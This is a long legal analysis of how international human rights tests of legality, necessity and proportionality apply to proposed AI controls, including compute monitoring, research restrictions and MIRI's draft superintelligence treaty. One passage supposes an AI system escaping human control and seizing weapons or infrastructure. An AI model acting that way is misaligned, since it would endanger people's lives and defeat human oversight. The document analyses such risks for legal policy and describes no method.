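# Human rights tests of legality, necessity and proportionality applied to AI risk controls

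## The treaties, the three-part test and the AI controls it is applied to

International human rights law allows a state to restrict most rights if the restriction has a basis in law, serves an aim that the treaty permits, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. Judges and UN experts developed this test for measures such as bans on demonstrations, telephone tapping and the seizure of books. Researchers who think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, have proposed that states monitor large concentrations of computing power, restrict some AI research and ban the training of some AI models. Governments may have to apply the same test to these controls, which would affect private life, publishing and scientific work, all of which human rights treaties protect. The harm the controls aim to prevent has not happened and might never happen,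 but it would be immense and would not be confined to one country.

### The treaties and the bodies that interpret them

The global treaty on civil liberties is the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (ICCPR), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 16 December 1966. It entered into force on 23 March 1976 and now binds more than 170 states. The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of eighteen independent experts, supervises the treaty. The Committee publishes general comments, which explain how it interprets a right or a duty, and issues decisions, called Views, on complaints by individuals against states that have accepted the complaints procedure. General comments and Views carry authority as interpretations of the treaty, but they do not bind states as a court judgment would, and nobody can enforce them. A government that ignores one can expect questions at its next review.

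On the same day, the General Assembly adopted a companion treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR), which covers work, health, education and, importantly here, science. Its duties are looser because Article 2 obliges each state to take steps "to the maximum of its available resources" towards fully realising the rights over time (text from Refworld, the UN refugee agency's document library). By contrast, the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 31* (2004) makes clear that the duty to respect ICCPR rights applies immediately. The ICESCR has its own committee, whose general comments are also authoritative but not binding.

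The European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 is a regional treaty with its own court. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, and its final judgments bind the state that lost the case. Other member states treat these judgments as a guide to how the court would rule in similar cases against them. This is why most of the detailed case law on the test is European, even where the question arises under the ICCPR.

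Of the two countries that lead AI development, the United States has ratified the ICCPR but not the ICESCR, and China has ratified the ICESCR but only signed the ICCPR. Neither accepts individual complaints to the Human Rights Committee or belongs to the Council of Europe. The European Court of Human Rights, which has developed the law on these questions furthest, therefore has no jurisdiction over either country. It does have jurisdiction over the Netherlands, where the company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines is based.

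The Strasbourg court also gives national authorities some latitude, called the margin of appreciation, in judging what is necessary. The classic statement is in *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976), a case about a book for schoolchildren that the English authorities had seized as obscene. The court reasoned that a government in daily contact with conditions in its own country is often better placed than an international court to assess a need. The margin tends to be wide on national security or where European states disagree among themselves, and narrow where a measure restricts political speech or intrudes on intimate aspects of private life. In every case, the court makes the final decision. The UN Human Rights Committee's 2011 general comment on freedom of expression rejects the concept for that right, so the committee could find a violation on facts where the Strasbourg court finds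 none.

### The test in order

*Using Human Rights Law to Inform States' Decisions to Deploy AI* (Murray, 2020) gives the European form of the three-part test, under which a measure should be in accordance with the law, pursue a legitimate aim and be "necessary in a democratic society". Murray's example is police use of live facial recognition, but the same test applies when a state restricts AI. In practice, a court asks one question before these three and splits the last of them in two.

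1. Interference: does an act of the state restrict the exercise of a protected right? If not, the state has nothing to justify.
2. Legality: does the restriction rest on a law that people can find and understand, and that guards against arbitrary use?
3. Legitimate aim: does the treaty article concerned allow restrictions for this purpose?
4. Necessity: does the restriction answer a pressing need, and does it go no further than that need demands?
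5. Proportionality: does what the restriction achieves justify the harm it does to the right?

A measure violates the right if it fails any of the last three parts of the test, or any element within them. For example, a measure with no basis in law violates the right even if its aim is vital, and a pointless ban is unnecessary even if its statute is impeccable.

The sources differ on where proportionality belongs in the test. In the Strasbourg formula that Murray quotes, it is part of necessity, alongside a "pressing social need" and reasons that are "relevant and sufficient". Separating the two is still useful because they require different evidence. Necessity depends largely on what alternatives exist, but a measure with no alternative can still fail because it is disproportionate.

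Murray also argues that a state should do this analysis before it acts, keep a record of it, and state its objective in some detail. He considers "preventing crime and protecting public order" too broad because it describes everything the police do. An objective of "making AI safe" would also be too broad.

### A funeral home in Quebec

The UN Human Rights Committee's *Communications Nos. 359/1989 and 385/1989* (1993), usually known as *Ballantyne v. Canada*, concerned shop signs. Gordon McIntyre, an undertaker in a Quebec town of 15,600 people, about 5,600 of them English-speaking, had a sign that read "Kelly Funeral Home". In July 1988 an official of the province's language commission told him that the sign broke the Charter of the French Language and gave him fifteen days to report what he had done about it. He took the sign down. That December the Supreme Court of Canada struck down several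 sections of the Charter. One week later the provincial legislature passed a new act that kept the French-only rule for outdoor signs and shielded it from most constitutional challenge. McIntyre complained to the Committee, as did a painter and a designer whose customers mostly spoke English.

The Committee first found, without difficulty, an interference with freedom of expression, because article 19 of the ICCPR covers commercial advertising and the province had forbidden some. The rule also easily met the legality test, because it was in a published statute and its wording (outdoor signs "shall be solely in French") was clear.

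Quebec's aim of protecting the French language was harder to assess, because it is not on article 19's list of permitted purposes. The nearest item is respect for the rights of others, and the Committee took "others" to mean Canada's French speakers, a minority in the country as a whole. But it found that an undertaker's advertising in English did not harm their right to use French.

The Committee decided the case on necessity. It accepted that French speakers were in a vulnerable position but held that the province could protect them in other ways, for example by requiring signs in both languages. It found a violation on 31 March 1993 and did not need to weigh proportionality separately. If a French-only rule had been the only workable protection, the Committee would have had to weigh the benefit to French against McIntyre's lost business and the exclusion of English from signs on the street.

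The Committee's Views did not bind Canada, but within months Quebec changed the law to allow other languages on signs as long as French clearly predominated. The clause that shielded the old rule would have lapsed after five years anyway, so it is hard to say how much the Committee influenced the change. Disputes over AI controls are mostly about what AI systems do and how likely they are to do it, whereas nobody in this case disputed the effects of the signs or their likelihood.

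### The Siracusa Principles

The ICCPR uses the word "necessary" without defining it. To interpret it, lawyers most often use the Siracusa Principles, named after the Sicilian city where 31 experts in international law met in the spring of 1984. The American Association for the International Commission of Jurists started the project, and the Commission itself, a non-governmental body of judges and lawyers, co-sponsored it with two academic institutes. According to the Commission's introduction to the *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1984), the project was a response to governments that had been declaring martial law and states of emergency on pretexts to repress their own people.

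No state signed the Siracusa Principles, and they are not binding. The UN circulated them in 1985 as an annex to one of its documents, which made them easy to cite. Their weight comes from how closely they track the treaty and how often others have relied on them. The experts who drafted them were concerned about generals inventing emergencies, not about governments acting too slowly against a danger nobody has seen yet.

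Three of the principles do most of the work in what follows. Under Principle 10 of the UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), a limitation is "necessary" only if it

- rests on one of the grounds that the relevant article recognises,
- responds to a pressing public or social need,
- pursues a legitimate aim, and
- is proportionate to that aim.

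Any assessment of necessity must also rest on "objective considerations", so the sincere alarm of a minister is not enough.

Under Principle 11, the rule of the least restrictive means, a state shall use "no more restrictive means than are required" to achieve its purpose. A milder measure counts as an alternative only if it would also achieve that purpose, so the result depends a good deal on how the state describes the purpose. If Quebec had defined its purpose as keeping English off its streets, bilingual signs would not have counted as an alternative. This is why an earlier part of the test requires a specific and permitted aim.

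Principle 12 places the burden of justifying a limitation on the state. This principle has support from a more authoritative source, the UN Human Rights Committee, which also requires states that restrict a right to "demonstrate their necessity". In most cases the burden of proof makes little difference, because the facts are available to anyone who looks. But when the evidence about a danger is thin on both sides, whoever carries the burden is likely to lose.

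### Limitation and derogation

Everything so far concerns limitation, the restriction of a right that a treaty allows in ordinary times. A state can also derogate, which means declaring a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation and suspending some of its treaty obligations while the emergency lasts. The conditions for derogation are much stricter. For example, the danger must be actual or imminent, and some rights, including the right to life and freedom from torture, stay in force throughout.

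A government may not choose freely between limiting a right and derogating from it. Under Principle 53, a derogation is not strictly required, and so not lawful, where ordinary limitations would be adequate to deal with the threat. A government that wants to control AI therefore starts with limitations, and nearly all the argument is about them.

A state can rely on a limitation clause to pursue very grave aims, and it does not have to wait until the danger is imminent. The size of a threat, even one as large as human extinction, does not by itself bring it under the emergency rules.

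### The controls in their most detailed form

Most proposals for AI controls are a few paragraphs long, which makes them hard to test. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is an exception because it contains a draft treaty. The four researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit which holds that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone. They define artificial superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they want states to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and a new Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections.

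The draft measures training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer does to train a model. It measures hardware against Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with code and data; approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site; monitoring |
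| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Groups of chips with more than the capacity of 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Controlled or prohibited |

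These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the draft would have prohibited it. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory owns, so the rules would affect universities but not hobbyists.

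The limit on cluster size reinforces the limits on training compute. Sixteen H100s working at half their theoretical speed, in the low-precision arithmetic common in AI training, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, someone with an undeclared cluster just under the size limit could reach the monitored band, at 10^22 FLOP, in roughly a week, but would need about two years to reach the prohibited band, at 10^24 FLOP.

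Scher and colleagues would rather have set limits by what a model can do, but they chose FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The choice makes sense as engineering but is a legal weak point, because a rule based on size will catch some harmless models and miss any dangerous one that is small.

They also spend several pages on whether a milder plan would be enough. This is in substance an argument about the least restrictive means, though they do not call it that. They argue for restricting research as well as training because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that pace, what takes 10^24 FLOP now would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and a cluster too small to monitor could do it in a week. A limit on training alone would therefore stop working unless states lowered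 it again and again, until they were inspecting home computers. The threefold trend might not continue under a halt, but the argument is the kind the test requires because it explains why the milder measure would fail.

The draft is a proposal that no state has adopted. It says that the political will for it does not exist, that its text is illustrative and that many of its numbers are guesses. Its four drafters republished it under the same title in July 2026, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026). *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text from If Anyone Builds It, says its drafters are "not well-versed in international law". According to MIRI, the MIRI draft uses the words "necessary" and "proportionate", but applies them to cyber and military action against states or groups that try to build superintelligence. Such action falls under a different body of law from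 the one that protects a researcher or a company's customers.

The measures enacted so far are milder. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. The United States also restricts exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment. None of these measures prohibits training a model because of its size. The EU threshold for extra duties is ten times the level at which the MIRI draft would prohibit training.

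### Orders and voluntary pauses

Human rights treaties bind states. The UN Human Rights Committee says the ICCPR's obligations have no "direct horizontal effect", which means that one private party cannot invoke them as such against another. If an AI laboratory halts a training run because its own managers fear the model, no interference has taken place, no matter how many people lose their projects. If a ministry orders the halt, the order is a state act, and where it restricts the exercise of a protected right, the government must justify it at every step of the test. National law may go further. In some countries individuals can sue businesses directly over economic and social rights, as the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *ICESCR General Comment No 24* (2017) notes, but they do so under that country's law.

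"State" includes every branch and level of government. Canada was held responsible for a provincial language law, and the United States would be responsible under the ICCPR for a Californian ban on AI models. An international agreement would normally apply to laboratories through national legislation, as when the United States passed an act in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to its companies. That legislation would be the interference to which the three-part test applies, and the government that passed it could not cite its constitution to excuse a violation.

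The treaties bear on private conduct indirectly, because states have a positive obligation to protect people against private acts that would impair their rights. Under General Comment No. 31, a state can violate the ICCPR by failing to take appropriate measures or to exercise due diligence against such harm. A government that does nothing about a dangerous laboratory may therefore also be in violation.

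A state can also pressure a laboratory into a decision without ordering it. Suppose an official tells a laboratory that its export licence will be at risk unless it pauses, and the laboratory then announces a voluntary pause. The word "voluntary" should not settle the matter, since what counts is whether an act of the state restricted the right. But a researcher who wanted to complain would first have to prove that the conversation took place, and there would be no published law to examine.

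## Working out which right is restricted, whose it is, and which aims are allowed

To assess a state's order or statute, an assessor first identifies the right it restricts and the people who hold that right. The permitted aims depend on the right, because each treaty article has its own list. A purpose that would justify keeping a meeting out of a dangerous building may not justify suppressing a scientific paper. The assessor can settle these points before studying how the law is drafted.

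### The rights that each control restricts

Compute monitoring mainly restricts privacy, which article 17 of the ICCPR and article 8 of the European Convention protect. A register of who rents AI chips, and for what work, contains information about cloud companies' customers, who may range from doctoral students to banks. An inspector who reads a customer's code or training data intrudes further. Some customers may drop projects they would rather not explain to an official, which would affect their expression, though a complainant would find this hard to prove.

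Restrictions on research affect freedom of expression most directly, because article 19 of the ICCPR protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". A paper's readers therefore have a claim, as does its author. Researchers also have the right to science under the ICESCR. A rule against collaborating on a forbidden topic restricts freedom of association, and an order that stops an AI engineer from leaving the country restricts the freedom of movement in article 12 of the ICCPR.

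A ban on an AI model deprives the company that trained it of the use of something it paid to build. The ICCPR contains no right to property, so the company's property claim depends on regional treaties. In Europe it rests on Protocol No. 1 to the *European Convention on Human Rights*, which protects possessions but lets a state control their use in the general interest. That standard is looser than any list of aims in the Convention itself. Users of the model lose a means of finding and producing information. The company may also have a claim to freedom of expression, if a court accepts that model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are a form of expression.

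One control can restrict several rights, and the assessor must apply the test to each. Under the MIRI draft agreement, a laboratory planning a mid-sized training run must hand over its code and data and wait for approval. The handover affects privacy, while the wait delays scientific work and perhaps publication, so a government would have to justify each separately.

### Companies and individuals as complainants

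A cloud company and its customers may object to the same order, but they cannot all complain to the same body. Article 34 of the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950), known as the European Convention, allows applications to the Strasbourg court from "any person, non-governmental organisation or group of individuals". The court counts private companies as non-governmental organisations.

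In *Google LLC and Others v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated Google's freedom of expression. Google had refused to remove certain videos from YouTube, some of them political, and had not restored monetisation to the channel of Tsargrad TV, whose owner was under American and European sanctions. Google was fined very heavily in the resulting Russian proceedings, according to the court's notice of the case, *Judgment concerning Russia* (2025). The ruling became final in October 2025. McGonagle (2025), in *Violation of Big Tech's free speech rights by Russia*, places it in an emerging line of cases on the free expression of online platforms themselves.

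Muraca (2026), in *Recommender systems, platform power and the case Google LLC and others*, argues that reasoning used against Russia might weaken the protection of free expression against powerful platforms in liberal democracies. The same worry applies to AI, because the largest developers are best placed to use the ruling against a safety control. They would need further argument, though, because Google was defending its decisions about other people's videos, and a company that wants to train a model is not obviously expressing anything yet.

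The UN Human Rights Committee considers complaints only from individuals, because the Optional Protocol that created the procedure refers only to them. In *J. R. T. and the W. G. Party v. Canada* (1984), a man and a political party complained about losing the use of a telephone service through which they had spread anti-Semitic messages. The Committee rejected the whole complaint, and it rejected the party's part because a party is not an individual.

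The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 31 still expressly allows the people behind a company to argue that an act against it violated their own rights. In *Singer v. Canada* (1994), which concerned the same Quebec rules on English signs as the funeral home case, Allan Singer complained in his own name, and the Committee treated him as the victim and found a violation. A researcher could likewise complain about a ban that stopped her from publishing, even though her laboratory could not complain itself. A shareholder who had only lost money would probably fail, since the ICCPR does not protect property.

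These rules determine who can bring a case, and they matter less to a government lawyer drafting a control. Almost any AI control that affects a company also affects staff or customers who have rights of their own, so the control has to pass the test whether or not the company can bring a case.

### The aims on each list

The table lists the aims that each article permits. The public order column also covers the European Convention's narrower equivalent, "the prevention of disorder or crime".

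| Article | Right | National security | Public safety | Public order | Health | Rights of others | Further aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICCPR 12 | Movement | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Morals |
| ICCPR 17 | Privacy | – | – | – | – | – | No list; forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference |
| ICCPR 19 | Expression | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Morals; reputations of others |
| ICCPR 21 | Assembly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Morals |
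| ICCPR 22 | Association | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Morals |
| European Convention 8 | Private life | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Morals; economic well-being of the country |
| European Convention 10 | Expression | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Morals; territorial integrity; reputation of others; confidential information; authority and impartiality of the judiciary |
| European Convention 11 | Assembly and association | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Morals |

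The most important gap for AI is that article 19(3) of the ICCPR does not list public safety as a permitted aim. A government that suppresses a dangerous paper can tell the Strasbourg court that it acted for public safety, but it must rely on a different aim before the UN Human Rights Committee. Article 12 also omits public safety, although the drafters plainly knew the term, since they used it in articles 21 and 22.

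Article 17 lists no permitted aims, but the UN Human Rights Committee's reading of the word "arbitrary" removes most of the freedom this might give governments to monitor compute. *The Tradition of Human Rights Limitation Conditions and Safeguards in International Law*, a Temple Law School briefing for negotiators of a cybercrime treaty, quotes the Committee's view that even an interference with a basis in law must fit the ICCPR's aims and be reasonable in the circumstances. In practice, a government should name an aim that the other articles allow.

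Temple Law School also points to article 4 of the ICESCR, which permits limitations on the right to science "solely for the purpose of promoting the general welfare in a democratic society". The drafting history suggests that the treaty's drafters deliberately avoided listing specific aims because they feared governments would cite them by reflex. Preventing a catastrophe clearly promotes the general welfare, so the aim of a restriction on research is easy to establish under the ICESCR but needs more care under the ICCPR.

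### Whether catastrophic AI risk is a matter of national security

None of the lists mentions catastrophic technological risk, so a government has to classify it under a listed aim. Officials are likely to choose national security, which carries political weight and for which the Strasbourg court tends to allow states a wide margin of appreciation. Under the ICCPR, however, the term has a narrow meaning. Siracusa Principle 29 confines it to protecting the nation's existence, territorial integrity or political independence against "force or threat of force". Principle 30 excludes local or relatively isolated threats to law and order, and Principle 31 forbids using national security as a pretext for vague or arbitrary limitations.

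The UN Human Rights Committee adopted this definition almost word for word in its 2020 general comment on peaceful assembly, adding that the threat must be "credible".

An attack by a hostile state fits the definition. If that state used AI to disable a country's power grid and air defences before an invasion, the attack would clearly involve force, so a control that keeps advanced chips from that state has a permitted aim. Losing a commercial lead to a rival certainly does not amount to force, but lawyers disagree about whether a cyberattack without physical damage does.

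Whether an engineered pandemic falls under national security depends on who caused it and how. If an army or armed group released a virus designed with a model's help, that would be force in any ordinary sense, and a pandemic is not a local threat. The case of a lone attacker is less certain, and an accidental laboratory leak involves no force at all. A government writing a rule years in advance cannot know which of these it will face, so national security alone is a poor basis for a rule about AI and biology.

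Loss of control over an AI system, with no human aggressor, is the hardest case and the one that worries MIRI most. Principle 29 does not specify who must use the force. An AI that took over weapons or infrastructure and used them against people would be using force as most people understand the word, and could threaten a nation's existence.

But Principle 3 requires limitation clauses to be read strictly and in favour of the right, and a "threat of force" normally comes from somebody who makes the threat. A large asteroid would also endanger the nation's existence, but it would be odd to call it a threat of force. A government might still persuade a court, especially in Strasbourg, where the Convention does not define national security and, according to Temple Law School, judges defer more to states about their aims. Relying on that argument alone would be unwise when better headings are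 available.

### Public safety, health, order and the rights of others

Public safety is the aim that most naturally fits the danger. Principle 33 defines it as protection against danger to people's lives or physical integrity, or serious damage to their property, whatever the source, so it covers harm from a rogue AI system. Principle 34 also requires the law to provide adequate safeguards and effective remedies against abuse. A government should rely on public safety where it is a permitted aim, but the ICCPR does not list it as one for restrictions on publishing.

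Protecting public health is a suitable aim for controls against the pandemic, whoever is to blame. Under Principle 25, a state may act against a serious threat to the health of the population, but its measures must be "specifically aimed at preventing disease or injury" or at caring for the sick and injured. A rule requiring developers to test whether a model can help someone design a pathogen meets that condition. A cap on all training at 10^24 FLOP probably does not, because it would also stop models that have no biological capabilities. Using Principle 25 to justify controls against an AI takeover, on the argument that a takeover would cause "injury" on a vast scale, would stretch a principle about disease and medical care.

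Public order is on every ICCPR list in the table. Principle 22 defines it as the rules that ensure the functioning of society, or the fundamental principles on which society is founded. A catastrophe that ended organised society would fall within almost any reading of that definition, but a government could also describe nearly anything as a threat to the functioning of society. In its general comment on assembly, the UN Human Rights Committee warns states against relying on a vague definition of public order to justify overbroad restrictions. Principle 22 also counts respect for human rights as part of public order, so a government that invokes public order has to include the restricted right in what it claims to protect.

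Protecting the rights of others is the most useful aim to cite, because it appears on every list of permitted aims and the most important of those rights is the right to life, which the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* calls "the supreme right". Under Principle 35, the rights of others extend beyond those in the ICCPR. When an ICCPR right conflicts with a right from outside the treaty, Principle 36 gives special weight to the ICCPR right if it has no limitation clause. The right to life has no such clause, and a company's property claim comes from outside the ICCPR, so the principle favours a control that protects life over that claim. It does not settle a conflict between life and free expression, since the ICCPR protects both.

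A government that cites other people's right to life must connect the particular paper, chip or training run to a danger to life. Quebec cited the rights of French speakers against the funeral home's sign, and naming those rights was not enough. To restrict the publication of dangerous AI research, a government is safest citing the right to life of others in both systems, supported by public order under the ICCPR and public safety in Strasbourg.

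### Whether future generations count as "others"

Many people who worry about human extinction care most about the people who would never be born. The treaties were not written with them in mind. Article 2 of the ICCPR obliges each state to protect "all individuals within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", which is hard to apply to people who do not exist yet. If extinction happened, they never would exist, so it is difficult to say whose right the state would have failed to protect.

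A wider reading of "others" has some support. Principle 35 does not limit the term to people who could bring a complaint themselves, and General Comment No. 36 describes climate change as a threat to the ability of present and future generations to enjoy the right to life. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), a climate case, the European Court of Human Rights similarly acknowledged the growing burden on future generations, but it held that states owe their legal duties under the Convention to people now alive.

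A government seldom needs to rely on the rights of future people to establish a legitimate aim. An AI catastrophe that cut off future generations would also kill people who are alive now, and protecting their right to life is a sufficient aim. Future people could matter more when a court weighs the benefit of a control against the harm it does, because there might be an enormous number of them.

### Government intervention at different stages of AI

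The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* applies the three-part test to measures that governments have taken or proposed. The initiative brings together technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics. The brief divides AI into infrastructure (such as chips, data centres and energy), development (such as preparing data and training models) and deployment (what happens once people use the product). Compute monitoring falls under infrastructure, limits on training fall under development, and a ban on using or distributing a finished model falls under deployment.

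| Stage | Legality | Legitimate aim | Necessity and proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Often easier to show, because budgets and export controls go through public procedures; harder for informal pressure | National security and economic development, which often pass | Effects on rights are indirect and diffuse but may be broad |
| Development | Needs clear, duly enacted law, since a government can target expression directly | Same aims, but a heavier burden to explain them where harm is direct and foreseeable | Flexible rules do better than ideological mandates or vague threats |
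| Deployment | Must define precisely what is prohibited and who is liable | Easier to justify but also easier to abuse; risk of a chilling effect | Must be narrow, especially where companies police speech for the state |

The observation about infrastructure matters most for compute monitoring. A rule about chips does not mention any opinion or publication, so a person whose project never went ahead has trouble showing that the rule restricted their expression. The Global Network Initiative argues that the breadth of such rules calls for particularly careful proportionality analysis, including of unintended effects. It also notes that tracing chips could compromise privacy if users' own devices became trackable or open to attack. This effect is much more direct than the effect on expression, so an assessor has reason to start with privacy when looking at compute monitoring.

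The initiative accepts too broad a range of legitimate aims. It says that economic development often justifies measures on infrastructure, yet it earlier quotes the list of aims in article 19(3) of the ICCPR, which does not include economic development. Of the articles in the first table, only article 8 of the European Convention, which covers private life, allows an economic aim. A government may not restrict publication to help its chip industry, but it may subsidise the industry, because a subsidy does not normally restrict anyone's rights.

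### Safety as a cover for other aims

That difference gives governments a reason to describe an industrial policy as a safety measure. Siracusa Principle 6 and article 18 of the European Convention both forbid states to use a permitted restriction for any purpose other than those it is permitted for. The Global Network Initiative makes the same point about AI, warning governments not to use the "race" between countries as "a pretext or blank check".

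Mixed motives are common in this field. According to the same brief, governments restrict transfers of chip technology for national security while promoting self-sufficiency and economic development. The United States offers federal land for AI data centres in return for an "appropriate share" of American-made semiconductors. China and Russia require local content in the AI infrastructure that the state buys.

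In *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that a restriction with both a permitted and a hidden purpose violates article 18 only if the hidden purpose was predominant. A complainant can rarely prove this from a minister's speeches, so the evidence has to come from how the measure works.

A government might ban training above 10^24 FLOP because it fears losing control of large models. If it exempts a favoured domestic company without requiring extra safeguards, the exemption is hard to justify on that ground, since local ownership does not make a model easier to control. A threshold just above that company's largest model and just below a foreign rival's would also be suspicious, unless technical advisers had recommended the figure beforehand. Internal records would help show why the government made these choices, which is one reason Murray advises states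 to write down their analysis before they act. The most damaging evidence would be an offer to lift the ban in exchange for lower tariffs, because no government that believed the ban protected its citizens' lives would give it up for a trade concession.

The timing of a restriction is weaker evidence of its aim. The Global Network Initiative reports that the rise of the Chinese company DeepSeek led to American proposals that could introduce chip tracking, amid concern that restricted chips were reaching China through third countries. That timing is consistent with fear of an uncontrolled military build-up, but also with a wish to protect American companies from a competitor.

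The MIRI draft agreement would face a geopolitical version of the same suspicion, because American and Chinese inspectors would approve other countries' training runs. The best answer is that the prohibition would also bind American and Chinese laboratories, which have the most to lose from it. That answer would no longer work if the two governments later exempted their own laboratories.

Judges are often reluctant to accuse a government of bad faith, and they may not have to when a ban exempts a national champion. The exemption also undermines the claim that the ban is necessary, because the state has left the danger in place. A court can accept the stated aim and still find a violation on that ground.

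## Writing an AI control that counts as law

A government with a permitted aim still needs a law that authorises the restriction. That law must be accessible to the public and precise enough for people to foresee the consequences of their conduct, and it must contain safeguards against arbitrary use of the power. Meeting these requirements is largely a drafting task, and a rule that looks clear to an AI engineer can still fail them.

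### What courts and UN experts require

The leading case is *The Sunday Times v. the United Kingdom* (1979). Families were suing Distillers, the company that had sold thalidomide in Britain, over severe birth defects caused by the drug, and the newspaper had prepared an article on whether the company had been negligent. In 1972 an English court forbade publication under the law of contempt of court, which judges had developed without a statute. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that unwritten law can support a restriction, but it required that people be able to find out which rules apply to them and to foresee, to a reasonable degree and "if need be with appropriate advice", what an action may lead to. It did not require certainty, because the law has to keep up with changing circumstances.

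The contempt rule narrowly passed the legality test. Some senior English judges supported the ban because they objected to public pressure on a company in the middle of a lawsuit, others because the article prejudged the case. The newspaper argued that the principle against prejudgment was new. The Strasbourg court had doubts about that principle's precision but decided that the newspaper could have foreseen a risk, partly because lawyers had warned the editor that this article went further than earlier ones. The court then ruled against Britain on necessity, by eleven votes to nine. Evrigenis (1979), in *Case of the Sunday Times v. the United Kingdom (No. 1)*, voted with the majority but thought that the ban failed on legality too.

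A large AI company, like the newspaper, has lawyers to warn it. A doctoral student who rents chips by the hour probably has no lawyer, so a law that covers both should be clear enough for her to understand without one.

Paragraph 25 of the UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 34 (2011), on freedom of expression, also requires a law to be precise and accessible to the public. It adds that the law may not give officials unfettered discretion and must guide them on which expression they may restrict. The requirement for guidance came from a non-governmental organisation, according to the committee's record of the drafting. A state that cannot show the committee a legal basis for a restriction fails the legality test.

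The Siracusa Principles, in the UN Economic and Social Council's text, have four rules on what counts as law. Principle 15 requires a national law of general application that is in force when the state applies the restriction. A decision by an international AI body therefore needs national legislation behind it, and a minister's letter to one laboratory is not enough by itself. Under Principles 16 and 17, the law may not be arbitrary or unreasonable, and its rules must be clear and accessible to everyone. Principle 18 requires safeguards and effective remedies against abuse. For an AI licence, someone outside the licensing agency must at least be able to overturn a refusal.

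Publishing the statute is not enough if the real rules are in an internal manual. The European Court of Human Rights' *Silver and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1983) concerned prisoners whose letters the authorities had stopped. A statute and published rules authorised the censorship, but much of the detail was in orders to prison staff that lacked the force of law. The court would not count those orders towards foreseeability where prisoners had no way of knowing what they said. An AI agency that keeps its working definition of "dangerous research" in staff guidance would have the same problem. (Secret monitoring needs a different version of foreseeability, because warning the target would defeat it.)

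### Criminal penalties and retroactive offences

The rules are stricter if a breach can lead to a criminal conviction. Article 15 of the ICCPR forbids states from convicting anyone of an act that was not a crime under national or international law when it was committed, or from imposing a heavier penalty than the one that applied then. The UN Human Rights Committee also reads the article as requiring offences to be defined clearly and precisely. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights has a similar ban, and the European Court of Human Rights does not let judges extend an offence by analogy if this disadvantages the accused. A state does not necessarily avoid these rules by calling a penalty "administrative", because the court looks at the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty.

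A state may not suspend this protection, even in an emergency. Siracusa Principle 69 also treats it as customary international law, which would bind China even though China has signed but not ratified the ICCPR.

If a country bans training above 10^24 FLOP in 2027, it cannot punish a company for having trained a model above that threshold in 2026, but it can forbid the company to keep running the model after a stated date, because running it then is a new act. Article 15 makes an exception for acts that were already criminal under the general principles of law recognised by the community of nations. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that states might explore extending crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately seek to develop superintelligence at the expense of humanity. States could agree on such a crime for the future, but they could hardly claim that the community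 of nations already recognises it.

Changes in the middle of a project are more awkward. Under the MIRI draft, the director-general of the Coalition Technical Body may change the FLOP thresholds immediately, for thirty days, if inaction poses a security risk. If a laboratory is halfway through an approved run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP when the director-general lowers the limit to 10^23, the state could order it to stop and punish it for continuing after it learned of the order, but could not punish it for the work it had already done, even though that work exceeds the new limit.

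### Thresholds, capability standards and lists

The EU AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can estimate in advance whether a model will exceed this threshold, so the rule is precise, provided that the law says which operations count. The MIRI draft, for example, counts large searches over training settings if they change the model's parameters, and has a rule for comparing operations done at different levels of numerical precision.

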